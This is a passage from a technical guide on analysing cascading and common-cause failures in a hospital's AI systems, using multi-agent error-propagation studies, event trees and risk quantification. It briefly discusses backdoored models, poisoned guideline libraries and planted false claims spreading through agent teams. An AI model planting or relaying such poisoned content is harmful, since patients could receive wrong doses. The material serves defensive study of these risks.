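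The hospital could reasonably scan the embedding model, which is small and stored on its own computers. If the scan finds something, the contractor should replace the model rather than try to repair it. If it finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model is clean, and the contractor still needs to know who published it. The hospital cannot scan Provider A's model. It can ask the provider how it screens training data, and it can keep the assistant from acting on its own, so that a doctor could still stop a hidden behaviour from taking effect.

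## Tracing how one failure spreads and whether backups fail together

A wrong dose in the guideline library can harm a patient only if the index copies it, the assistant quotes it and a doctor prescribes it. After identifying where a fault could start, the hospital's analyst works out where it could spread and whether the backup meant to contain it would fail for the same reason.

### Four routes

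A failure in one system can bring down others in four ways. The examples are invented.

- An error passes along a chain. The assistant describes a condition as needing little monitoring, the bed scheduler uses that summary, and the bed manager accepts the proposal. At every step the input looks normal.
- Load shifts onto what remains. The contractor runs three copies of the gateway, each at 70% of its capacity. If one stops, the other two need to run at 105%, so they slow down or stop too.
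- A feedback loop makes a failure worse. Provider A slows down, the gateway repeats its unanswered requests, and the extra requests slow Provider A further.
- A shared cause stops several systems at once. A power cut in the server room takes down the gateway and the alert model.

Failures that share a cause are common-cause failures rather than a cascade, but they belong in the same analysis because the shared cause can disable the backup that should have stopped a cascade.

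To trace a failure, the analyst starts at one component on the map and follows every arrow that leaves it. For each receiving system, the analyst asks what it would do with an input that is late, missing or wrong, whether anyone would notice, and where its output goes. The trace ends at a control that would stop the failure, or at one of the hospital's named losses. The analyst can trace the LiteLLM attacks the same way, since each stolen password gave the attackers access to the next system.

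A map of normal data flows may not show work moving from Provider A to Provider B, because that happens only after something has gone wrong. The analyst should add an arrow for every fallback route, in a different colour, and note how much spare capacity the fallback has.

### The blackout of 2003 and the AWS outage of 2025

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout traced its start to Ohio, where alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stopped working without warning at 2:14 p.m., so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. At 2:41 the server running the alarm software failed. A backup server took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the servers but did not ask the operators whether the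 alarms were working again.

Over the next hour, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. When a line shuts down, its current moves to other lines. The first was carrying 44% of its rated load when it failed, the second 88% and the third 93%. Shortly after four o'clock a fourth line, by then overloaded, disconnected, and within minutes the failure had spread across eight states and Ontario. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time would have prevented the wider collapse, which cut off more than 60,000 megawatts. The operators had no reason to do this because they could not see the problem.

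The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on October 19 and 20, 2025, began with a much smaller fault. According to Amazon, several copies of a program update the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used database service. In the company's Northern Virginia region, one copy fell behind and applied an old list of addresses just as another was deleting old lists. This left the database running but without an address, so other software could not find it.

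Engineers restored the address in less than three hours. By then the failure had spread to the system that manages Amazon's rentable servers, which depends on DynamoDB to keep track of them. When DynamoDB came back, this system tried to re-register so many servers at once that requests timed out before it could finish them and went back into the queue. Engineers had to hold back new work and restart parts of the system to break the loop. Customers could not start new servers normally until about 14 hours after the first fault.

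The hospital should therefore plan for recovery as well as failure. If the alert model's server stops for two hours, it misses eight rounds of scores for 400 patients, or 3,200 scores in all. Working through that backlog in order would delay the scores that nurses need now, so the software should skip to the latest readings.

### When errors die out and when they grow

Suppose an AI agent carries out a task in ten steps, each of which succeeds 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently and nobody corrects a mistake, the whole task succeeds with a probability of

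0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Almost one task in five goes wrong, although each step looks reliable. For 95% of tasks to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. A final check that caught half of the failed tasks would still leave about 9% of all tasks wrong.

Errors can also branch. If each error reaches three other systems and each accepts it with a probability of 0.3, one error produces 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new errors on average. The number of new errors then shrinks each round, and the total, including the original, is about ten. If the probability of acceptance rises to 0.4, each error produces 1.2 new ones on average, and after ten rounds there are about six times as many new errors per round as at the start. A small increase in the probability of acceptance can therefore make errors multiply instead of dying out.

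These figures are averages. Even at 1.2, an error has a 56% chance of dying out by itself, because the first few systems may happen to reject it. If a planted error disappears in a single test, that is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

The calculation also assumes that a system drops an error after passing it on once. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a model that allows for errors that persist. In its early stages an error spreads if

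β × ρ > δ

where β is the probability that an agent accepts an error from a neighbour in one round, δ is the probability that an agent holding the error drops it by the next round, and ρ is a measure of how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads messages from three others, ρ is 3. The simple calculation above is the case where δ is 1. With an acceptance probability of 0.3, the error then dies out, because 0.9 is less than 1. But if agents drop errors only half the time, 0.9 is more than 0.5 and the error grows.

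In the hospital, δ is close to zero for any error saved in the library, because the assistant can read it again every day. The condition never predicts growth in a one-way chain with no loops, because ρ is zero there, but an error can still travel the whole length of the chain.

### Experiments on groups of agents

Xie and colleagues tested how far one error spreads in six popular frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. They planted a false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. The error spread one agent at a time when the agents worked in a chain, and almost at once when they all read one another's messages.

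Where an error started mattered just as much. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached only 10% of them in one framework and 16% in the other. The later the researchers stepped in, the more work the agents had already based on the error, rising from one round at the second step to an average of 3.9 rounds at the sixth.

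The 100% figure probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because agents tend to follow their standing instructions. When the researchers instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, it almost never reached the final result in most settings, but with one framework it did in 47% of runs on logic and calculation problems.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that agents made on their own and found a more encouraging result. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that the evidence supported less. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. When they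 followed individual claims from one agent to the next, they found corrections in 35% of cases and worsened errors in only 7.3%.

Accuracy still fell from 0.789 to 0.769, because the agents also deleted some claims and changed others that had been right. An answer can contain fewer unsupported statements simply because it contains fewer statements overall. In the hospital's case, a shorter answer that had lost its kidney warning would score better on the first measure.

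Part of the fall in scores may also just be the difference between two models, because GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first in the main runs and Llama-3-70B third. Their average scores are identical to the averages for those places. In further runs that changed the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, still lower than its 0.42 in first place, so some of the improvement does seem to come from revising earlier answers.

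These two experiments measured whole teams, whereas Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict a team's behaviour from measurements of its members. They ran the same question twice, once normally and once with an error added, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. If one agent passes on 60% of a change and the next passes on 50%, an error that goes through both should arrive at 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of its original size. If the error can also arrive by another path, the method adds the two contributions. The full method tracks four kinds of error at once and accounts for one kind turning into another.

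Across three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. A simpler method that related the first error to the final answer and ignored the agents in between scored 0.47. The new method was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25 for the simpler method. The new method is therefore useful for deciding which arrangement of agents to worry about, but much less useful for estimating how much harm an error would do.

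The method also helped to find the source of a fault. When the researchers disabled one agent, the method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most. About 100 measurements per agent gave fairly stable estimates, and a contractor could collect that many in a test copy of the hospital's system.

The most important finding for the hospital is that an error does more damage in a shared input. When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with about two to four points when the same kind of error reached only one agent. The guideline library is a shared input, because Provider A's and Provider B's models both read it. An hour spent checking the library should therefore protect more patients than an hour spent adding another agent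 to review the answers.

### Agents that work across organisations

Suppose the bed scheduler became an agent that could arrange transfers with agents at neighbouring hospitals. The hospital could still map its own side, but a failure might now start or end somewhere it cannot inspect. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, list conditions that make such failures more likely. Five of them apply directly to the transfers:

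- Words have different meanings. One hospital's "monitored bed" has a nurse checking readings every hour, and another's has continuous monitoring. A standard form does not help if both hospitals fill in the same field with different things in mind.
- Organisations share a model without knowing it. The neighbours may also use Provider A, and nobody has to tell the others.
- Agents make the same decision at the same time. Five agents see that one hospital has six free beds, and each sends it three patients.
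- Each organisation's records stop at its own door. When a transfer goes wrong, no single log contains the whole story.
- Some actions are hard to reverse. Once a patient is in an ambulance or a record has left the hospital, undoing the mistake takes the other side's cooperation.

Reid and colleagues warn about three risks within a single organisation: agents that exchange free text, agents that defer to one another's opinions, and teams in which nobody checks the final result against the original task. Fixed forms are among the best remedies they propose. A form with a compulsory field for kidney function stops the process if that field is empty, whereas a fluent paragraph can omit kidney function without stopping anything.

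The framework presents a selection of risks with supporting evidence, much of it from simulations, but gives no estimate of how often each one causes harm. Simultaneous decisions are the risk with the clearest real precedent. Reid and colleagues point to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off US share values.

### What a shared cause does to a backup

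Suppose Provider A and Provider B are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down at the same time 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or less than an hour a year.

Nuclear engineers use a correction called the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that also strike its backup. If a tenth of each provider's downtime has a shared cause, the calculation has two parts:

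- shared outages: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001;
- separate outages that happen to overlap: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081.

Together they come to about 0.0011, or 0.11%. The hospital would be without both providers for about nine and a half hours a year, eleven times the estimate that assumes independent outages. Shared outages make up more than 90% of that time.

A third provider with the same weakness would save only about 40 minutes a year, while halving the beta factor to 0.05 would save more than four hours. The money is better spent on making the second provider different from the first.

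Nobody knows the beta factor for two AI providers, and one hospital would need many years of outages to measure it. The analyst can still list what the two have in common. Both depend on the same gateway, internet connection and library, and they may also share a supplier of computers. If the gateway stops, the hospital loses access to every provider behind it. FirstEnergy's backup server had the same kind of flaw, because it was separate hardware running the same stalled program.

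### How often language models make the same mistakes

A backup can also be available but wrong, if Provider B's model makes the same mistakes as Provider A's.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and more answer options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A hospital that buys the two best models may therefore get less protection from the second than it expects.

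The same weakness affects checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the earlier study, challenges the usual reading of such results. It argues that two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When the researchers estimated each question's difficulty and allowed for it, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some turned slightly negative.

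But they found that this correction can hide a real similarity. If every model in the comparison has the same blind spot, the questions they all miss will look hard. In a test with simpler prediction models, closely related models seemed unrelated until the researchers added different kinds for comparison. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that measured similarity depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the analyst includes.

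This is a good reason not to treat 60% as a fixed property of language models. It matters less to the hospital, which needs to know how often both models fail together, whatever the reason. Suppose 80% of doctors' questions are easy and each model gets 1% of them wrong, while 20% are hard and each gets 21% wrong (invented figures). Each model's overall error rate is 5%, so multiplying the two rates suggests that both will fail on 0.25% of questions. Even if they fail independently on questions of equal difficulty, the true figure is

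0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.21² ≈ 0.0089

or 0.89%, more than three times as high. The contractor can measure this directly by putting the 200 test questions to both models and counting the ones that both get wrong.

### Programs written by agents

The same problem appeared in conventional software in an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Working independently, 27 people each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, all from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The result weakened the case for N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program side by side and takes the majority answer.

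In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases. They ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

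Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. Changing the programming language does not help if the error is in how the model interprets the problem before it writes any code.

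Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The groups were good at outvoting that program but bad at catching mistakes that many programs shared, so the worst groups still failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit on a wider range of tasks, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Combining five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups built from a single model achieved less than 30% of that improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming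 language or the wording of the request.

### Three chatbots down on the same day

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. The overlap alone does not establish a common cause. It has at least three possible explanations: coincidence, a shared supplier, or users of one failed service overloading the others.

Coincidence is a more plausible explanation for simultaneous outages than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that each service has 24 two-hour outages a year, spread randomly over day and night. Three particular services would be down together about once in 460 years. But outages may cluster in working hours, when traffic is high and engineers release changes. If outages happened only during the same 40 working hours each week, those three services would be down together about once in 26 years. Six popular services form 20 possible groups of three, so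 some group would be down together about once every 16 months.

The explanations predict different evidence:

| Evidence | Coincidence | Shared supplier | Displaced traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start times | No clear pattern | Almost the same | One service fails first, the others minutes later |
| Type of error | Different at each company | Similar, such as failed connections to one data centre | Slow answers and messages that the service is busy |
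| Traffic just before the failure | Normal | Normal | Rises sharply at the second and third services |
| Other companies | Unaffected | The supplier's other customers fail too | Other chatbots become busier |
| Recovery | At separate times | Close together, after the supplier's repair | Pressure eases once the first service returns |

Company statements can settle only part of this, because each company can say what broke in its own systems but knows little about its competitors'. A notice that engineers have fixed a problem confirms the outage without explaining it, and a company that reports unusually high demand may not know where the new users came from. The most useful evidence would be minute-by-minute traffic and error records from all three companies, and the status history of any supplier they share. More than one explanation can also be true, for instance if a supplier's fault stops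 one service and its users then overload another.

The hospital can collect some evidence of its own about why both providers failed together by having the gateway record the time and type of every failed request to each one. The cause affects what the hospital should buy. If Provider A and Provider B share a supplier, it needs a second provider that doesn't depend on that supplier. If Provider A's customers switch to Provider B during an outage and overload it, the hospital needs a contract that reserves capacity at Provider B, because otherwise the backup will be busiest when the hospital needs it. If the overlap was chance, the present arrangement may be good enough.

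### Circuit breakers

Automatic retries can turn a brief slowdown into a long outage. Suppose the doctor's screen, the gateway and Provider A's own software each try a request up to three times before giving up. One question can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to a server that is already slow.

A circuit breaker, a software rule that cuts off a connection after repeated failures, stops this. The hospital's gateway might stop calling Provider A after five failures in a minute, wait 30 seconds and send one test request. The gateway resumes normal traffic if the test succeeds and waits again if it fails. Only one layer should retry, and the waiting times should vary slightly so that thousands of customers do not all return in the same second.

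A breaker sometimes cuts off a service that would have recovered by itself, and a more sensitive setting does this more often. It also moves the load elsewhere, so if the gateway's breaker sends every question to Provider B, it may overload Provider B. The last fallback should therefore be something that cannot overload in the same way, such as a searchable copy of the guidelines that doesn't use a language model.

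An ordinary breaker reacts to errors and delays, so it would miss an assistant that responds quickly but gives wrong answers. The hospital needs a second kind that monitors the content of the answers. For example, the scheduler could stop using the risk scores and alert the bed manager if the share of patients rated "stable" jumps from 70% to 90% within an hour. Reid and colleagues recommend similar breakers for shared markets, along with compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect. A ten-minute delay before a transfer becomes final would give a person time to notice that five hospitals had chosen the same beds, but it would also hold up every urgent transfer unless staff could override it.

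### Independent checks

A check can stop an error only if it has the power to block it. Xie and colleagues tested a software layer between agents that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them, and in its stricter settings it looks up uncertain claims in a reference collection. They planted false claims, often worded to look official, and compared three settings of the layer with simpler defences.

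| Defence | Error kept out of the final result | Usable result without the error | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| New layer, fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| New layer, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| New layer, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| A guard checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
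| A guard checks who may pass work to whom | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The two guards in the last rows blocked most errors, but mainly by preventing the agents from finishing. A hospital that judged systems only by blocked errors would have bought one that rarely answers. The strict setting gives five more usable results per hundred than the fast one, but it uses nearly three times as many tokens and so costs roughly three times as much.

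When the researchers removed the layer's power to block messages, the system used almost five times as many tokens as it did with no defence, and the error was kept out of only 3% of results, compared with 2% with no defence. Warnings that nobody had to act on therefore gave almost no protection. The layer also depends on its reference collection, so if someone had already poisoned the hospital's library, the software would confirm the wrong dose.

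An independent check uses a different source as well as a different reviewer. A pharmacist who reads only the passage supplied by the assistant can check whether the assistant copied it correctly, but looking up the dose in the national guideline can also catch a corrupted library. Reviewers should form their own opinion before seeing anyone else's, because Reid and colleagues report that language models tend to drift towards the majority view, right or wrong. These checks take time. In an invented example, if doctors ask 600 questions a day and each check takes two minutes, the hospital needs 20 hours of pharmacists' work a day. It can realistically check only the answers that could do the most harm, such as doses of high-risk drugs.

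### Isolation

Isolation keeps a failure in one part from reaching another. The alert model should keep scoring patients when the gateway is down, and the scheduler should be able to propose beds without the assistant's summaries. The hospital can also give each system its own passwords and share of computing power, so that a flood of questions to the assistant does not slow the alerts.

Isolation costs money because spare capacity sits idle most of the time. It can also make everyday decisions worse, since a scheduler without the assistant's summaries has less information about each patient. Separate copies also diverge, as the backup library did when its nightly copying stopped, so the hospital has to test them. Once a quarter, at a quiet hour and with extra staff on the wards, the IT department could switch off one provider to check whether everything else still works. If the assistant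 stops on some wards, the hospital can then discover this during a planned test rather than a real outage.

The most drastic form is to give up a small part on purpose, as FirstEnergy's operators could have done by cutting power to part of Ohio. The hospital might switch off the assistant's summaries for all non-urgent patients when Provider B is close to its limit. Somebody on duty must have the authority to do this without calling a meeting.

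### Concentration across a whole sector

An organisation can't see some shared causes of failure by analysing only its own systems. For example, 20 hospitals in a region might each use Provider A, with Provider B as backup. The backup looks sensible in each hospital's analysis, but if Provider A fails, all 20 will switch to Provider B at once, and it may not have enough capacity for them.

Financial supervisors already look for this pattern. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including important subcontractors. Supervisors combine the registers to see how many firms depend on each supplier, how important those firms are, whether the supplier supports critical work, and how easily the firms could replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 suppliers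 as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppliers named as critical come under direct European oversight.

A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the suppliers' shares. If three AI providers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of a region's hospitals, the result is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, where 1 would mean a single supplier. But if the two largest rent computers from the same cloud company, 80% of the hospitals depend on that company, and the same calculation for cloud companies gives 0.68. A register that lists only direct suppliers would miss this. A regional health authority could get a better picture by collecting every hospital's dependency inventory, but the combined list would need protection because it would also be useful to an attacker.

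Spreading hospitals across more suppliers does not always make them safer. Suppose the largest provider is down 0.5% of the time and the smaller ones 1%. If all 20 hospitals choose the largest, they will lose a combined 880 hours or so of service a year, half as many as if they all used smaller providers. But they will lose those hours at the same time, so no neighbouring hospital will have a working system and room to take their patients.

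## Estimating combined scenarios and deciding what to fix first

The hospital cannot afford every precaution its analysts have suggested, from reserved capacity at a second provider to independent checks of the library. To choose among them, it needs to estimate roughly how likely the most serious chains of events are and how much each precaution would help. FMEA scores cannot provide these estimates, because they cover one failure at a time and multiplying ranks does not produce a probability.

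### An event tree for an altered guideline

Suppose a pharmacist now reads through the library's changes once a week. The team wants to know how often an altered guideline could still lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong dose. An event tree starts with the alteration and branches wherever the outcome could differ. Each probability assumes that everything before it has already happened. These figures are invented:

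1. Someone alters a dose in the library: 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years.
2. The pharmacist's check misses the change: 0.4.
3. The assistant repeats the wrong dose to a doctor: 0.5.
4. A doctor accepts the answer and prescribes that dose: 0.3.

The frequency of a wrong prescription is

0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.003 a year

or about once in 330 years. The last two probabilities cover the whole time the altered document stays in the library. Figures for a single question would be misleading here, since a 1% chance per question becomes a 63% chance over 100 questions.

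Now suppose the alert model drifts. Engineers adjust the new oxygen sensors too far, so the sensors read slightly low and the model sends out a flood of false alerts. Doctors and pharmacists spend their days reviewing patients who are fine. The pharmacist skims the library's changes and now has a 0.8 chance of missing an altered dose, and the chance that a hurried doctor accepts it rises to 0.6:

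0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.012 a year

| How the alteration ends | Times a year, normally | Times a year, with false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist catches it | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| The pharmacist misses it, but the assistant never repeats it | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| The assistant repeats it, but no doctor accepts it | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| A doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 0.003 | 0.012 |

The risk is four times higher because drift has weakened two of the controls that should have stopped a compromised document from causing a cascade. Attackers are no more active, and the assistant is no worse. A team that scored the risks separately would give the altered guideline a frequency of 0.003, list the false alerts as a nuisance for nurses, and miss that a badly adjusted sensor makes an overdose more likely.

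A yearly average can also hide how much higher the risk is during the flood. If the flood lasts three months of the year, the average risk is 0.75 × 0.003 + 0.25 × 0.012 = 0.00525, and more than half of it comes from those three months. If an attacker times the change to fall in those months, 0.012 is the more realistic figure.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

The hospital's tree is a small example of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a reactor might have a serious accident. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. They then find the combinations of later failures that lead to the same outcome, calculate a frequency for each combination and add the frequencies.

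The hospital would therefore add other ways for a wrong dose to enter the library. Suppose pharmacists make a serious typing error 0.2 times a year. A misplaced decimal point is easier to notice than a dose an attacker chose to look plausible, so the check misses only 10% of these errors and doctors accept 10% of those that reach them. If the assistant is as likely to repeat these errors as the attacker's doses, at 50%, they add 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, which brings the normal total to 0.004.

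Fault trees can supply the probability of a branch that depends on several faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that analysts assessing human error consider people's training, procedures and working conditions. The false alerts are a working condition that affects both pharmacists and doctors, so they make separate controls fail together, just as the shared faults behind the beta factor do.

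Researchers have begun to adapt PRA to AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI-assisted cyberattacks. They estimate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempted attacks, the probability that every step succeeds, and the resulting harm. They split the frequency into the number of attackers and how often each one tries, because AI could increase either. They also estimate the risk without AI, to see how much AI adds. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks and do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that cascade over a long time.

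A PRA includes only the sequences that analysts have found. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that FMEA and fault trees have not proved effective at finding every unwanted interaction in digital control systems, and it is studying STPA partly for that reason. Around 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that US reactor studies were too optimistic because they considered only damage to the core and left out the spent fuel stored in pools. The hospital's tree similarly leaves out the possibility that a doctor opens the altered guideline without asking the assistant.

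### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram puts causes and consequences on one page. The analyst writes the critical event in the middle, draws a fault tree to its left and an event tree to its right, and marks the controls on the lines between them. For the hospital, the critical event is a wrong dose in the guideline library:

- Causes: a stolen password, a typing error, or an incorrect AI summary pasted into a guidance note.
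- Controls before the event: secure logins and limits on who can edit.
- Controls after the event: the weekly check, the doctor's own judgement, and pharmacists' checks of prescriptions for high-risk drugs.
- Consequences: a patient receives an overdose, or doctors stop trusting the assistant.

The team can also note beside each control what would weaken it. "Too many false alerts" would appear beside all three controls after the event, so even people who would never read the calculations could see the shared weakness. The diagram does not show how large the effect is, so it works best alongside the event tree.

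### Ranges and sensitivity analysis

The 0.4 chance of a missed alteration is uncertain, so the team gives each estimate a low and a high value as well as a best guess. In a sensitivity analysis, it reruns the tree with one estimate at a time set to its low or high value and the others at their best guesses. These invented ranges apply to the tree without false alerts.

| Estimate | Low | Best | High | Result with low value | Result with high value |
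|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alterations a year | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.0120 |
| Check misses the change | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0015 | 0.0060 |
| Assistant repeats the dose | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0018 | 0.0054 |
| Doctor accepts the dose | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0010 | 0.0060 |

The number of alterations matters most because the team is least sure of it. Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, but the high estimate for alterations is 20 times the low one, compared with three to six times for the other numbers.

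Setting all four estimates low gives 0.00006 and setting them all high gives 0.086, but they are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each estimate, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. If the team is 90% sure of each range, the estimates are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about 0.0003 and 0.016. A report to the hospital's managers should give that range as well as 0.003.

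The estimates are in fact related, as the false alerts showed. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified. A model with five estimates has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten estimates has 45, which is a good reason to keep a model small.

### Where the numbers come from

Field records are the best source if they include exposure, the number of opportunities for an event to happen. Suppose a national register lists 50 altered guidelines over five years. Calculating a rate also requires the number of hospitals that report to the register. If 200 hospitals report, the rate is 50 ÷ 1,000 hospital-years, or 0.05 per hospital per year, but if 2,000 report, it is 0.005.

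In the self-driving records mentioned earlier, Waymo's cars had the most exits from autonomous mode, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Collections of AI incidents usually lack a count of uses, so Pan and colleagues use them to learn about causes, not to estimate rates.

Even after ten years without an alteration at the hospital, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 a year, at the 95% confidence level.

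Experiments can supply some of the later probabilities. The contractor could alter 50 doses in a test copy of the library and ask the assistant about each one. If the assistant repeats 25 of the altered doses, the estimate is 0.5, with a 95% range of about 0.36 to 0.64, much narrower than the team's guess of 0.3 to 0.9. Doctors are harder to test because they will probably read more carefully if they know about the experiment.

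For the rest, the hospital has to rely on expert judgement. Murray and colleagues use a structured procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their level of confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. The experts then discuss their reasons and can revise their answers before the organisers combine them. A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

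Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and does not show that the other nine estimates were right.

The hospital should test its experts on questions it already knows the answers to, such as how many high-risk prescriptions pharmacists corrected last March. If an expert gives ranges with 80% confidence for 20 such questions, about 16 of the ranges should contain the true answer. If only nine do, the expert is overconfident, and the team should widen that person's ranges.

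For yes-or-no questions, the team can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability an expert gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. An expert who gave an event a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 0.5. A good score on ordinary hospital questions is only weak evidence that an expert can predict what attackers will do.

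Language models could make expert estimates cheaper. When Murray and colleagues had one play several experts, its estimates from two similar benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the estimates were consistent, but not that they were accurate. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is partly circular.

### The dispute over putting numbers on AI risk

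Specialists disagree about how much to trust such figures. Touzet and colleagues (December 2025) argue for at least some quantification. With numbers, a team can compare very different scenarios, find the step where a precaution would help most and state how confident it is. Numbers also expose hidden disagreements. A pharmacist and a doctor may both call a missed alteration "unlikely" and discover only later that one meant 5% and the other 40%.

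Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute, whereas a forecast of ten times more damage looks mistaken if damage stays the same. Regulators can set numerical limits too. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

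The main objection is that the figures look more precise than the evidence justifies. Some of the 22 experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues doubted that detailed models are worthwhile where data is scarce. More detail can create a false sense of accuracy, while small changes in poorly supported assumptions greatly change the result. Nobody can compare predictions with outcomes for catastrophes that have never happened.

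Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) makes the case more strongly, describing forecasts of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe as speculation made respectable by "pseudo-quantification". The criticism applies much less to the chance that a pharmacist misses a change, because the hospital can measure that chance, but it does apply to the number of attacks a year.

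Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt are a further problem. An attacker whose first 100 phishing messages fail learns from them before sending the next, so a model that treats every attempt as independent will underestimate the risk. They also warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones. *Dark Speculation* (2025) also points to the lack of agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk. It proposes combining imagined scenarios with the methods insurers use to estimate losses. This could help with rare events, but the results would still depend on which scenarios people imagined.

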